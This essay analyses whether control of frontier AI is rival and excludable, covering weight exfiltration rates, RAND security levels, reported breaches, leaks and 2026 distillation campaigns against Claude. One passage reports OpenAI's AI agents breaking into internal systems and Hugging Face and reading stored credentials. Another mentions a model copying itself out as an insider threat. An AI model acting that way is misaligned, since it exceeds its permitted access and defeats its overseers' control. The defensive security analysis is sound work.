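# Is control of frontier AI rivalrous and excludable, and what follows for conflict

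## What rivalry and excludability mean

In economics, a good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if an owner can keep others from using it at a cost worth paying. Economists developed these tests to work out which goods markets can supply and which governments have to pay for. The tests also apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some parts of AI may be like territory or oil, which one side can hold and the other cannot, as people assume when they talk of a race to control AI. Other parts may not be, so each part needs a separate answer.

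Rivalry and excludability bear on conflict because they determine what a taker gains and what the owner loses. An army that captures an oil field has the oil, and the former owner does not. A company whose designs are stolen can still use them, but it may no longer be the only one that can. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer 1990) gives three examples from the *Wall Street Journal*. Two former Du Pont employees had demanded $10 million from the company and threatened to reveal how it made Lycra. A former Intel employee was being sued over his alleged use of secrets from a company that claimed to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chip design. Investigators were looking into a firm that had made replacement blades for General Electric turbines from illicit copies of the drawings and metal formulas. A government that covets a rival's AI has to work out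 whether taking it would be more like capturing an oil field or copying a design, because espionage, trade restriction, sabotage, seizure and war work, if they work at all, against different kinds of asset.

### Four kinds of good

Paul Samuelson gave the idea of rivalry its modern form in 1954. He distinguished private goods, which people can divide among themselves, from collective goods, where one person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". Richard Musgrave emphasized exclusion. If nobody can exclude people who do not pay, few will pay, and the market will not supply the good.

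Economists were slow to see that rivalry and excludability are separate ideas. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds an economist still conflating them in 1948. Musgrave wrote in a 1959 footnote that a public good must be both non-rival and non-excludable, and in a 1969 paper he turned these conditions into the definition that textbooks still use. He also gave examples of goods that have one property without the other. The nectar in an orchard is rival because bees use it up, but the orchard's owner has no practical way to keep a neighbour's bees out. An uncrowded bridge is excludable because a toll gate can stop cars, but it is not rival, since one more car takes nothing from the drivers already there.

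In 1965, James Buchanan described goods that a group can share among its members while excluding everyone else, and called them club goods. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom added a fourth kind, common-pool resources, which people use up but cannot easily stop others from using.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
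| **Not rival** | Club good: a members' swimming pool | Public good: street lighting |

Samuelson objected to Musgrave's emphasis on exclusion. One could certainly put a toll collector on an uncrowded road, he wrote in a 1959 draft, "But should we?" Turning a driver away saves nobody anything, so the toll only destroys some benefit. Musgrave came to agree. But this argument is about everyone's combined welfare. A state that wants to stay ahead of another may shut it out of a non-rival good precisely to impose the loss that Samuelson counted as waste.

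### Crowding, locks and law

Hardly any good fits neatly into one of the four categories, so the Ostroms treated rivalry and excludability as running from low to high. Buchanan's later chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls the textbook definition of a public good "highly restrictive", and Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, can think of few pure cases beyond gravity and the view of the moon.

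A good can become rival as more people use it. A second swimmer in a pool barely affects the first, but as more people join, either the swimming gets worse or the club has to pay for more lanes. In Buchanan's theory, the best membership size is the point at which sharing the cost with one more person stops being worth the extra crowding. Well past that size, the pool is rival in any ordinary sense.

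Excludability depends on how much it costs to keep people out, compared with what the good is worth. A parking space at a shopping centre is clearly rival, since two cars cannot use it at once. But *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) gives it as an example of a good that is in effect non-excludable, because guarding it would cost more than the space is worth. The owner of computer code can exclude people through encryption or rely on a law against copying. Secrecy also keeps people out, but it requires guards and vetting, and it excludes people who could have been useful. Exclusion can become easier or harder while the good itself stays the same. For example, a television broadcast that anyone with a set could watch can be sold by subscription once somebody invents a way to scramble the signal.

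Scholars disagree about whether rivalry is inherent to a good. Romer treats rivalry as a purely technological fact about a good and lets only excludability vary with technology and law. Rayamajhee and Paniagua hold that neither property is inherent. They argue that a change in the institutions around a good can turn a club good into a public good, or a private good into a common-pool resource, as happens after some disasters. Romer's division seems the better guide for things like computer files, because a new law or a better lock changes who gets the file, but copying it still leaves the original intact. The other view is more plausible for services, because how soon a service gets crowded depends on how much capacity somebody decided to build.

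### A second factory needs no second design

Romer's own argument concerns what non-rival goods do to production. His example is a firm that makes disk drives. It spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory for $10 million and hires 100 workers. The factory turns out 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has "trillion", a slip of units.)

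To double its output to 4 million megabytes, the firm only has to double its rival inputs, by building a second factory and hiring another 100 workers. The engineers do not have to design the drive again, because both factories can use the same drawings at the same time.

Suppose instead that the firm had doubled the engineering as well. With 20,000 hours it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. Two factories and 200 workers then produce 6 million megabytes, three times the original amount from twice the inputs. If F is output, X the rival inputs (factory and workers) and A the non-rival input (the design), then for any multiple λ greater than 1:

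F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), and so F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

The equation on the left is the replication argument that duplicating every rival input duplicates the output. The inequality follows as long as a better design has any value.

When output grows in exact proportion to the rival inputs, paying each input the value of its marginal product uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the design. A firm that sold its drives at the cost of making one more could pay for the factory and the workers, but would never recover the cost of the 10,000 hours spent on the design. So anyone who pays for design work in the hope of profit has to charge more than the cost of making one more drive, and can't do so for long if competitors are free to use the drawings. Romer concludes that the technology behind economic growth is mostly non-rival and at least partly excludable. If it were not partly excludable,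 private firms would not have paid for it.

He acknowledges that copying a design is not strictly free, since it has to be stored on paper or disk, but the cost is trivial next to the cost of creating it, which is enough for his argument. He also distinguishes designs from knowledge in a person's head, which is rival. The ability to add, for example, is rival because the person who has it can only be in one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first.

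A thief who steals the drawings saves 10,000 hours of engineering but still has to spend the $10 million on a factory.

### Selling information gives it away

The owner of a design could try to sell it instead of guarding it, but Arrow (1962) explains in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* why this is hard. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until she has it, and then she no longer needs to pay for it. She may judge by what similar information has been worth in the past, but that is a poor guide to the item on offer. After a sale, unless the law prevents it, a single buyer can end the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost and reselling it.

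Law makes information only partly excludable. Arrow points out that it is very difficult to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins, that staff carry what they know from firm to firm, and that using information productively tends to reveal some of it. He saw some benefit in these leaks, because once information exists, society does best if everyone can have it for the cost of sending it. But the leaks also weaken the incentive to produce it.

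An owner who cannot safely sell information can use it alone, or keep it and sell what it produces. AI companies often do the second, which avoids part of Arrow's paradox because a customer can try a model without receiving a copy. Arrow's remark that using information reveals it still applies, because every answer a model gives provides a little evidence about how it works.

### What frontier AI is made of

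A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, along with the code to run them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the model does its tasks well, and the finished weights fit in a file.

Compute means the chips, and the time on them, that a developer needs to train a model and then to run it, a step called inference. A chip busy with one job is not available for another, so compute is much more like Romer's factory than his drawings.

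Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, images, computer code and records of people doing things. Talent is the researchers and engineers who know how to turn data and compute into good weights. Their knowledge includes a good deal that nobody has written down.

Treating a model's weights and the service that runs them as one good can mislead. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes an index that scores whole language models (models that read and write text) as quasi-public goods. Of the five models scored, Meta's Llama, whose weights people can download, ranks first with 0.767, and OpenAI's ChatGPT ranks last with 0.383. But the index measures non-rivalry by a service's capacity and number of users, so Qwen, which also has downloadable weights, gets only 0.30 on that measure. The low score reflects how busy the machines running Qwen are, even though the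 Qwen file itself is as easy to copy as any other.

### Three meanings of control

"Control of AI" can mean at least three things, and people conflate them. Possession means being able to use a frontier model, whether or not others can too. Exclusive control means possession plus the power to keep others from having it. A lead is one party's margin over its rivals, in capability or in time. A lead is rival even if nothing else in AI is, because two parties cannot each be ahead of the other.

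Suppose first that the developer keeps the weights secret. It has possession, and as long as its security holds, it has exclusive control of that file. But security doesn't stop a competitor from training an equally good model, and the developer would then have no lead. If a spy copies the weights, the developer can still use them, just as Du Pont could still make Lycra, but the thief gains possession and the developer loses exclusive control. How much of its lead the developer also loses depends on whether the thief has the chips to run the model and on what the developer has coming next.

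Suppose the developer rents the model out. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Customers possess the model only in the thin sense that they can use it until they are cut off. Because the developer can cut them off, it keeps exclusive control even with millions of users. The service is a club good. Another customer takes nothing from the rest until the chips are fully busy. After that, requests queue and the service becomes rival, though the weights remain non-rival. If a competitor is also a customer, the developer's lead over it shrinks to whatever the developer holds back, such as newer models or the freedom to retrain this one. A state that is a customer might accept this arrangement in quiet times but find it intolerable in a crisis.

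When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may download them, and the model is called open-weight. The developer still has possession, as does everyone with suitable chips, but it has permanently given up exclusive control because it cannot recall the copies. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it can be enforced only against people whom a court can reach. The weights are now close to a public good, though the machines needed to run them are not. The developer has also given up whatever part of its lead rested on this model, but it may still be well ahead if it publishes last year's weights and keeps this year's private.

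## Model weights can be copied without loss and are guarded by secrecy

Model weights are almost completely nonrival. An exact copy can do whatever the original can on suitable chips, and making it takes nothing from the owner. Romer conceded that reproducing a design takes a small amount of resources, which for weights means some disk space and copying time.

A country that loses an oil field knows it the same day, but a developer may not notice that somebody has copied its weights, because it still has them and can still serve its customers. It learns of the theft only if it was monitoring the data leaving its systems or if the copy turns up somewhere.

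A copy of a model's weights is valuable because the original is so expensive to train. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words. But someone who steals weights still needs chips to run them, just as the thief of Romer's disk-drive drawings still needs a factory.

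### Sending a terabyte

The file's size gives the owner some protection. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, and since a byte is 8 bits, that makes 8 trillion bits. If P is the number of weights, b the bytes for each and r the speed of the connection in bits per second, sending the file takes

t = 8Pb / r seconds.

At 100 megabits a second, t is 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second it is 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Storing each weight in two bytes would double both times.

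A developer can therefore exclude even people who have got past its other defences by limiting the traffic that leaves its systems. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had set preliminary limits on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. Unusually heavy traffic would reveal a theft, and security systems could then block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights without being noticed first.

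*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for guarding the most capable models, calls for a stricter version that does not depend on anyone noticing. Hardware would cap the rate at which data can leave, and each developer would set the cap low enough that copying the model takes impractically long. This works only if the model is much bigger than anything that legitimately has to leave, as the draft acknowledges.

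Whether that condition holds depends on what the model is for. One megabit a second is 125,000 bytes a second, or roughly 20,000 words of plain English. A person reads about four words a second, so the connection could serve about 5,000 readers at once. That may be plenty for a laboratory using a model for its own research. A chatbot with half a million people reading at once needs about 100 megabits a second, and if all that traffic used a single connection, a thief could send the weights out through it in a day. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. Given this arithmetic, the two groups may have had different uses in mind.

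This method does not protect small secrets. RAND focused on weights partly because a model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, contains much less information, and an engineer can memorize it and leave. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the point to the methods and know-how behind better models, some of which a person can convey in a brief conversation.

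### Five levels of security

The size of model weights only slows a thief down, so the owner also needs guards, vetting, locked rooms and well-built software. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and proposed five security levels, each describing the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same thing on everyone |
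| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed more as the levels rose. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

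Encryption is the usual way to protect a file, but it leaves weights exposed while they are in use, because chips need them in readable form to compute. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step to take, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fell short of what they wanted. If chipmakers solve the problem, weights will become more excludable but no more rivalrous, as broadcasts did when signals could be scrambled.

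Outsiders know little about which level the leading companies have reached, since publishing details of their defences would help attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserted that no company met SL3. Both statements may be true, because SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, and Anthropic listed more sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had work to do on.

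In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

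SL5 is still a plan. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic both contributed to their draft, without committing to endorse it. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It also treats an AI model that might copy itself out as a kind of insider.

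This kind of exclusion is expensive and can also hinder model development. The weights would sit on a network with no outside connections, with each copy kept in a single building, and anything too large to send out under the transfer cap would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access excludes researchers who could have been improving the model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, calls for a national effort to reach that level, apparently doubting that companies will pay for it by themselves.

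A developer may spend too little on protecting its weights because it weighs the cost of security against its own losses, and some of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Security that is worth paying for from a government's point of view may not be worth it to the company, so weights could be poorly guarded even if they are excludable in principle.

### Thefts and leaks so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is limited evidence of safety, because copying leaves the original intact, so a victim may not notice the theft, and a victim who does notice may not disclose it. Early in 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, but apparently got no algorithms or training data. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that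 the company told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner data had been stolen and the hacker seemed to have no ties to a government. The public learned of the breach from the press a year later.

The closest counterexample is a pair of breaches in 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered the first on October 6 and initially detected no access to customers' models or datasets. A second followed on October 24. In November the company disclosed that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a news report from Taiwan. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" without mentioning weights.

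If 林's account is right, the statement that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights needs only a small qualification. Part of a set of weights may not amount to a working model, and 林 does not say whose models they were or whether any was near the frontier. The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Greig describes a criminal group that was after money, and 林 connects the affair with a trade in stolen access to language models, in which the victim pays for the computing and the criminals sell it on. Unlike copying weights, that kind of theft uses up the victim's resources, and it can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day.

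In another intrusion that summer, OpenAI's own AI agents (models that can take actions on computers) broke into some of the company's internal systems and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, at OpenAI. No weights are known to have been stolen in this case either, but passwords and keys help keep weights secret.

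Leaks have a longer record than thefts. By 2024, RAND knew of one definite leak of a then-leading model, and perhaps a second. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, after the company had begun sharing the weights with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked through an early customer. Neither leak required anyone to break through security, because the developers had handed over copies and somebody passed one on. Arrow's point about selling information applies here even without a sale, since anyone who holds a copy can supply the world. Stronger security would have done little to prevent these leaks, but giving the researchers and customers only remote access would have helped, because they would never have held the weights.

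### What the victim loses

A theft costs the developer its exclusive control but not the model, and how much this matters depends on who the thief is.

A company that stole a model and sold access to it could take much of the victim's revenue, because it would have no training costs to recover and could charge less. But it would have to sell openly, so the victim might recognise the model and sue. A state's intelligence service could use the model for its own research or military planning without selling access, and the victim's sales might not fall at all. The victim would still lose part of its lead over that state, which might concern the victim's government more than the company.

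A developer whose weights are stolen also loses control over how people use the model. When it runs the model itself, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer and repair faults for everyone at once, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks like those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations, and in the hands of people with no commercial reputation to protect. Open-weight models give some indication of how readily people remove safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised the removal of their safeguards. Those models came from weights that developers had chosen to publish, and a stolen frontier model would presumably be more capable.

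The loss of safeguards mostly harms third parties, such as the targets of cyberattacks. It is the main part of the harm that a company has little commercial reason to consider.

### What the thief gains is time

Once copies have spread, nobody can recall them all. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the file can post it again. Even if a thief who kept the weights to himself agreed to delete them, the victim could not verify that he had no other copy. A peace settlement therefore cannot restore exclusive control of the weights the way it can return territory.

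Meanwhile the stolen model goes out of date. The victim releases a better one, competitors catch up, and eventually somebody publishes weights that are just as good. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. So what a thief gets is the use of a model for the period before he could have had an equal one anyway, by training it, renting it, imitating it or downloading it. In the simplest form,

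V = B × T,

where V is the value of the theft, B is the yearly benefit of the stolen model over the best one the thief could otherwise use, and T is the time in years until an equal model is available to him by the quickest other route.

Suppose a stolen model would give a government an advantage worth $2 billion a year, and the government would otherwise have an equal model in nine months. The theft is then worth $1.5 billion, or about half that if the advantage shrinks steadily over the nine months. The cost of training the model affects this value only through how long the government would otherwise have to wait, since a thief who could quickly train an equal model has little to gain from stealing one.

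Any delay in obtaining the weights reduces T by the same amount. If the weights leave at 1 megabit a second, the thief waits 93 days for a usable file, and in the $1.5 billion case about a third of the value is gone before he can run the model. A cap on outgoing traffic therefore lowers the return on theft even if it never leads to a thief being caught. Faster progress also shortens T if it brings an equal model to the thief sooner, but it may raise B too, so it does not necessarily make theft less attractive.

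The formula B × T leaves out a good deal. A thief with lasting access could take each new model and stay nearly level for years, so the estimate should then count the whole period of access. Catching up by theft also costs far less than a war, which gives a state that can steal one less reason to consider force. The formula could also understate, perhaps badly, the gain from stealing a model that can do AI research. Thiergart and colleagues design their standard mainly for a laboratory approaching fully automated research, where most of a model's value would lie in building better models. A thief could use such a model to develop his own next one, and he would keep that progress after the stolen weights were obsolete.

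It also measures only competitive advantage. If a leaked model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after three better models have come out, even if it is commercially worthless by then, though defences may improve in the meantime.

### Are weights a club good?

The club good label fits a secret model, although the club usually has one member, the developer, because customers share only the service. If the developer shares the weights with others, such as a cloud company or an allied government, the club becomes fragile in a way that Buchanan's examples, such as a swimming club, are not. Any member can release the weights to the public, so each new member makes them less secure, even though sharing them causes no crowding.

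After a theft, two parties hold the weights, and neither can exclude the other. Both can still exclude everyone else, and a thief who wants an advantage over third parties has good reason to. The weights therefore remain a club good, but the original owner no longer controls who has access, and the weights are only as secure as the less careful holder keeps them. For example, a state that steals a model and guards it badly may let a criminal gang obtain it.

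An open-weight model is not a club good, even if its licence restricts who may use it. A developer can make a model open-weight in an afternoon by publishing its weights, and a thief or careless customer can publish them without the developer's consent. The most the developer can then do to restore its exclusive position is to train a better model and keep those weights secret.

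## Capabilities can be imitated without taking the weights

Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, a competitor can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The developer can respond by closing the competitor's accounts. But the competitor can also reach the same capability without using the developer's model, either by applying published methods, which the developer cannot withhold, or by waiting for training to become cheaper.

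### How distillation works

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls the more advanced model in distillation the teacher and the other the student. Suppose a company has a decent language model that is poor at repairing software. The company sends many faulty programs to a stronger model, as any customer might. It runs the repaired programs, discards those that still fail and trains its own model on the rest as worked examples.

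Call a request x and the teacher's answer y. A student with weights θ gives that answer some probability, p_θ(y | x). With n worked examples, the company adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

L is low when the student gives the teacher's answers a high probability, so reducing L makes the student answer more like the teacher. The company ends up with its own weights without ever seeing the teacher's, and its model may be much smaller or have a different design.

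Google researchers published the method in 2015, for image and speech recognition. The student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible label, so a picture of a husky could also teach it how much a husky looks like a wolf. The seller of a language model can withhold those probabilities and send only text. An imitator then learns less from each answer, but can partly compensate by requesting more.

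The teacher can grade a student's answers as well as supply examples. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a task and the developer adjusts its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A student trained on grades does not have to copy the teacher's wording, and it might surpass the teacher on tasks that are easier to grade than to do.

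Developers routinely distill their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distill commercial models for research, mostly without objection. The dispute is about competitors who distill a model against the seller's terms.

### One price for two uses

A programmer who wants a bug fixed and a competitor who wants a training example of bug-fixing can send the same request, and the seller charges them the same price. If an exchange costs five cents, twenty million exchanges cost the competitor $1 million, far less than the cost of developing a frontier model. The seller cannot charge everyone for the value of its answers as training material, because most customers don't use them that way and would leave.

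Sellers therefore try to forbid the second use by contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the distillation they detected had broken their terms of service, but a contract is of limited help against a company that hides its identity or is beyond the reach of the seller's courts. Other laws give only partial protection. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Toner thinks that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

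A seller can also refuse suspicious customers. As Toner explains, many ways of identifying them would catch legitimate customers too, so the seller has to trade security against easy access. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from legitimate customers and its filter wrongly blocks one in 200 of them. It loses about $50 million a year in sales, so the filter is worth having only if it reduces the losses from imitation by more than that.

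Competition between sellers makes a strict filter even less attractive. Honest customers turned away by one developer can buy from another, and so can imitators. If several models are about equally good, an imitator only has to get past the most lenient seller's filter.

In September 2026, three American agencies suggested a less visible defence, in which a seller subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. This seems a serious objection, because a customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere, while one who unknowingly gets worse answers may act on them. Once the practice is known, honest customers also have some reason to doubt every answer they buy.

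### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases evidence from other companies.

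Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Unlike a thief with a single stolen copy, an imitator with continuing access can start learning from each new model almost as soon as it is released.

The White House took up the complaint on April 23 in NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to work with American companies to identify them. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

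Later events partly support that doubt. In a June 10 letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. A Reuters report carried by Euronext dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5, an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the dates are right, the campaign began the day before the White House memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

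On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named six companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the three agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
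| MiniMax | over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | none published | Extraction of reasoning and coding capability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | none published | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

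The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. A commercial breach of contract that a government tolerates gives another state far less justification for retaliating than an intelligence operation would.

China denies the charges. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment about the advisory.

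Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the evidence is in the sellers' own records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. It argues that distillation accounts for some of the Chinese progress that others cite as proof that the controls have failed. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their own models, and Toner, who warns against blaming Chinese progress on theft alone, considers the evidence of distillation strong. It seems well supported that the campaigns took place, but it is harder to tell how much the companies gained from them.

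### How much of the original ends up in the copy

The three agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. They also criticized the widely reported figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training spending because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

Toner had taken a more cautious view in April. She told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some steps in building a model, but cannot be used to steal a whole one. She could not tell from public information how much it had helped, and she thought several other factors were at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese engineers.

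Developers train frontier models on several trillion words, while the agencies accuse Z.AI of taking billions of tokens, perhaps a thousandth as much. A student model must therefore have learned most of its language and general knowledge from other material, which supports her on one point.

The number of answers a company collects is a poor guide to their value, though. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it good at tasks such as coding. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Most of that difference must have come from the later stage. Coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which the Chinese companies were allegedly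 after, also come largely from that stage. So a company with a good pretrained model might gain a lot from a fairly small number of answers, and distillation could be the core of its late-stage training while contributing very little to pretraining.

The White House conceded in its memorandum that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected benchmarks (standard tests) at a fraction of the cost (quoted in Defense One, 2026). One would expect this gap, because the student learns from the requests the imitator thought to send, and those are likely to resemble the tests on which the imitator hopes to do well. The student has fewer relevant examples to draw on when a task is unfamiliar.

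The gap matters more to some imitators than to others. A company that sells a cheap coding assistant needs a model that can handle common jobs, but an intelligence service looking for unknown software flaws needs one that can handle new problems. A copy may also lack the original's safeguards, which Anthropic considers unlikely to survive distillation. The original's developer would then lose control over misuse, as it would if someone stole the weights.

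Distillation also reduces the value of stealing weights. If the government in the earlier example already got half of the stolen model's advantage from a distilled copy, the theft would be worth $750 million to it instead of $1.5 billion. Distillation does not reduce the value of stealing capabilities that the developer does not sell.

An article in Just Security warns that imitation may discourage investment. A laboratory that extracts capabilities without paying to develop them can undercut the company that did pay, and the article argues that this erodes the economic basis of American leadership. Romer's disk-drive maker had the same problem with competitors who were free to use its drawings. Imitators would also lose if the leading developers stopped investing, because they would have no better model to learn from.

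### Published methods and falling costs

Followers can also catch up lawfully. Google's researchers published a description of distillation, and Google's competitors now use the method. An idea can spread quickly even when its inventor does not explain every detail. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in 2024, and other developers soon had their own reasoning models.

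Better methods make training cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Then they related capability to the amount of computing used in training:

C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, k measures how much capability rises when F is multiplied, and b stands for the quality of the methods.

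To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one set of methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and C stays the same, F can fall by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

A capability that costs $300 million in computing today would then cost $50 million in a year, about $8 million in two years and $1.4 million in three. The result is very sensitive to k, as the estimates from individual Llama families show.

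| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Llama 2) | $75 million | $19 million | $4.7 million |
| 6-fold (average) | $50 million | $8.3 million | $1.4 million |
| 20-fold (Llama 3.1) | $15 million | $750,000 | $37,500 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate, and their full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain each year. They excluded distilled models because a student model's compute total omits the compute used to train its teacher. The sixfold figure therefore mainly measures better methods, though frontier developers may also train on text generated by other models.

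The example assumes that the whole $300 million pays for computing in one final training run and that the price of computing stays the same. It leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and the chips needed to run the model afterwards. It also applies one rate at every scale. Ho and colleagues did the same because they had too little data to test whether large training runs gain more than small ones.

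The most questionable assumption is that the follower knows the latest methods, since many of them are trade secrets. After two years, a fully informed follower would have to spend $8 million, while one that learned everything a year late would have to spend $50 million. Secrecy can therefore delay a competitor considerably, even if nobody can keep a method secret for good.

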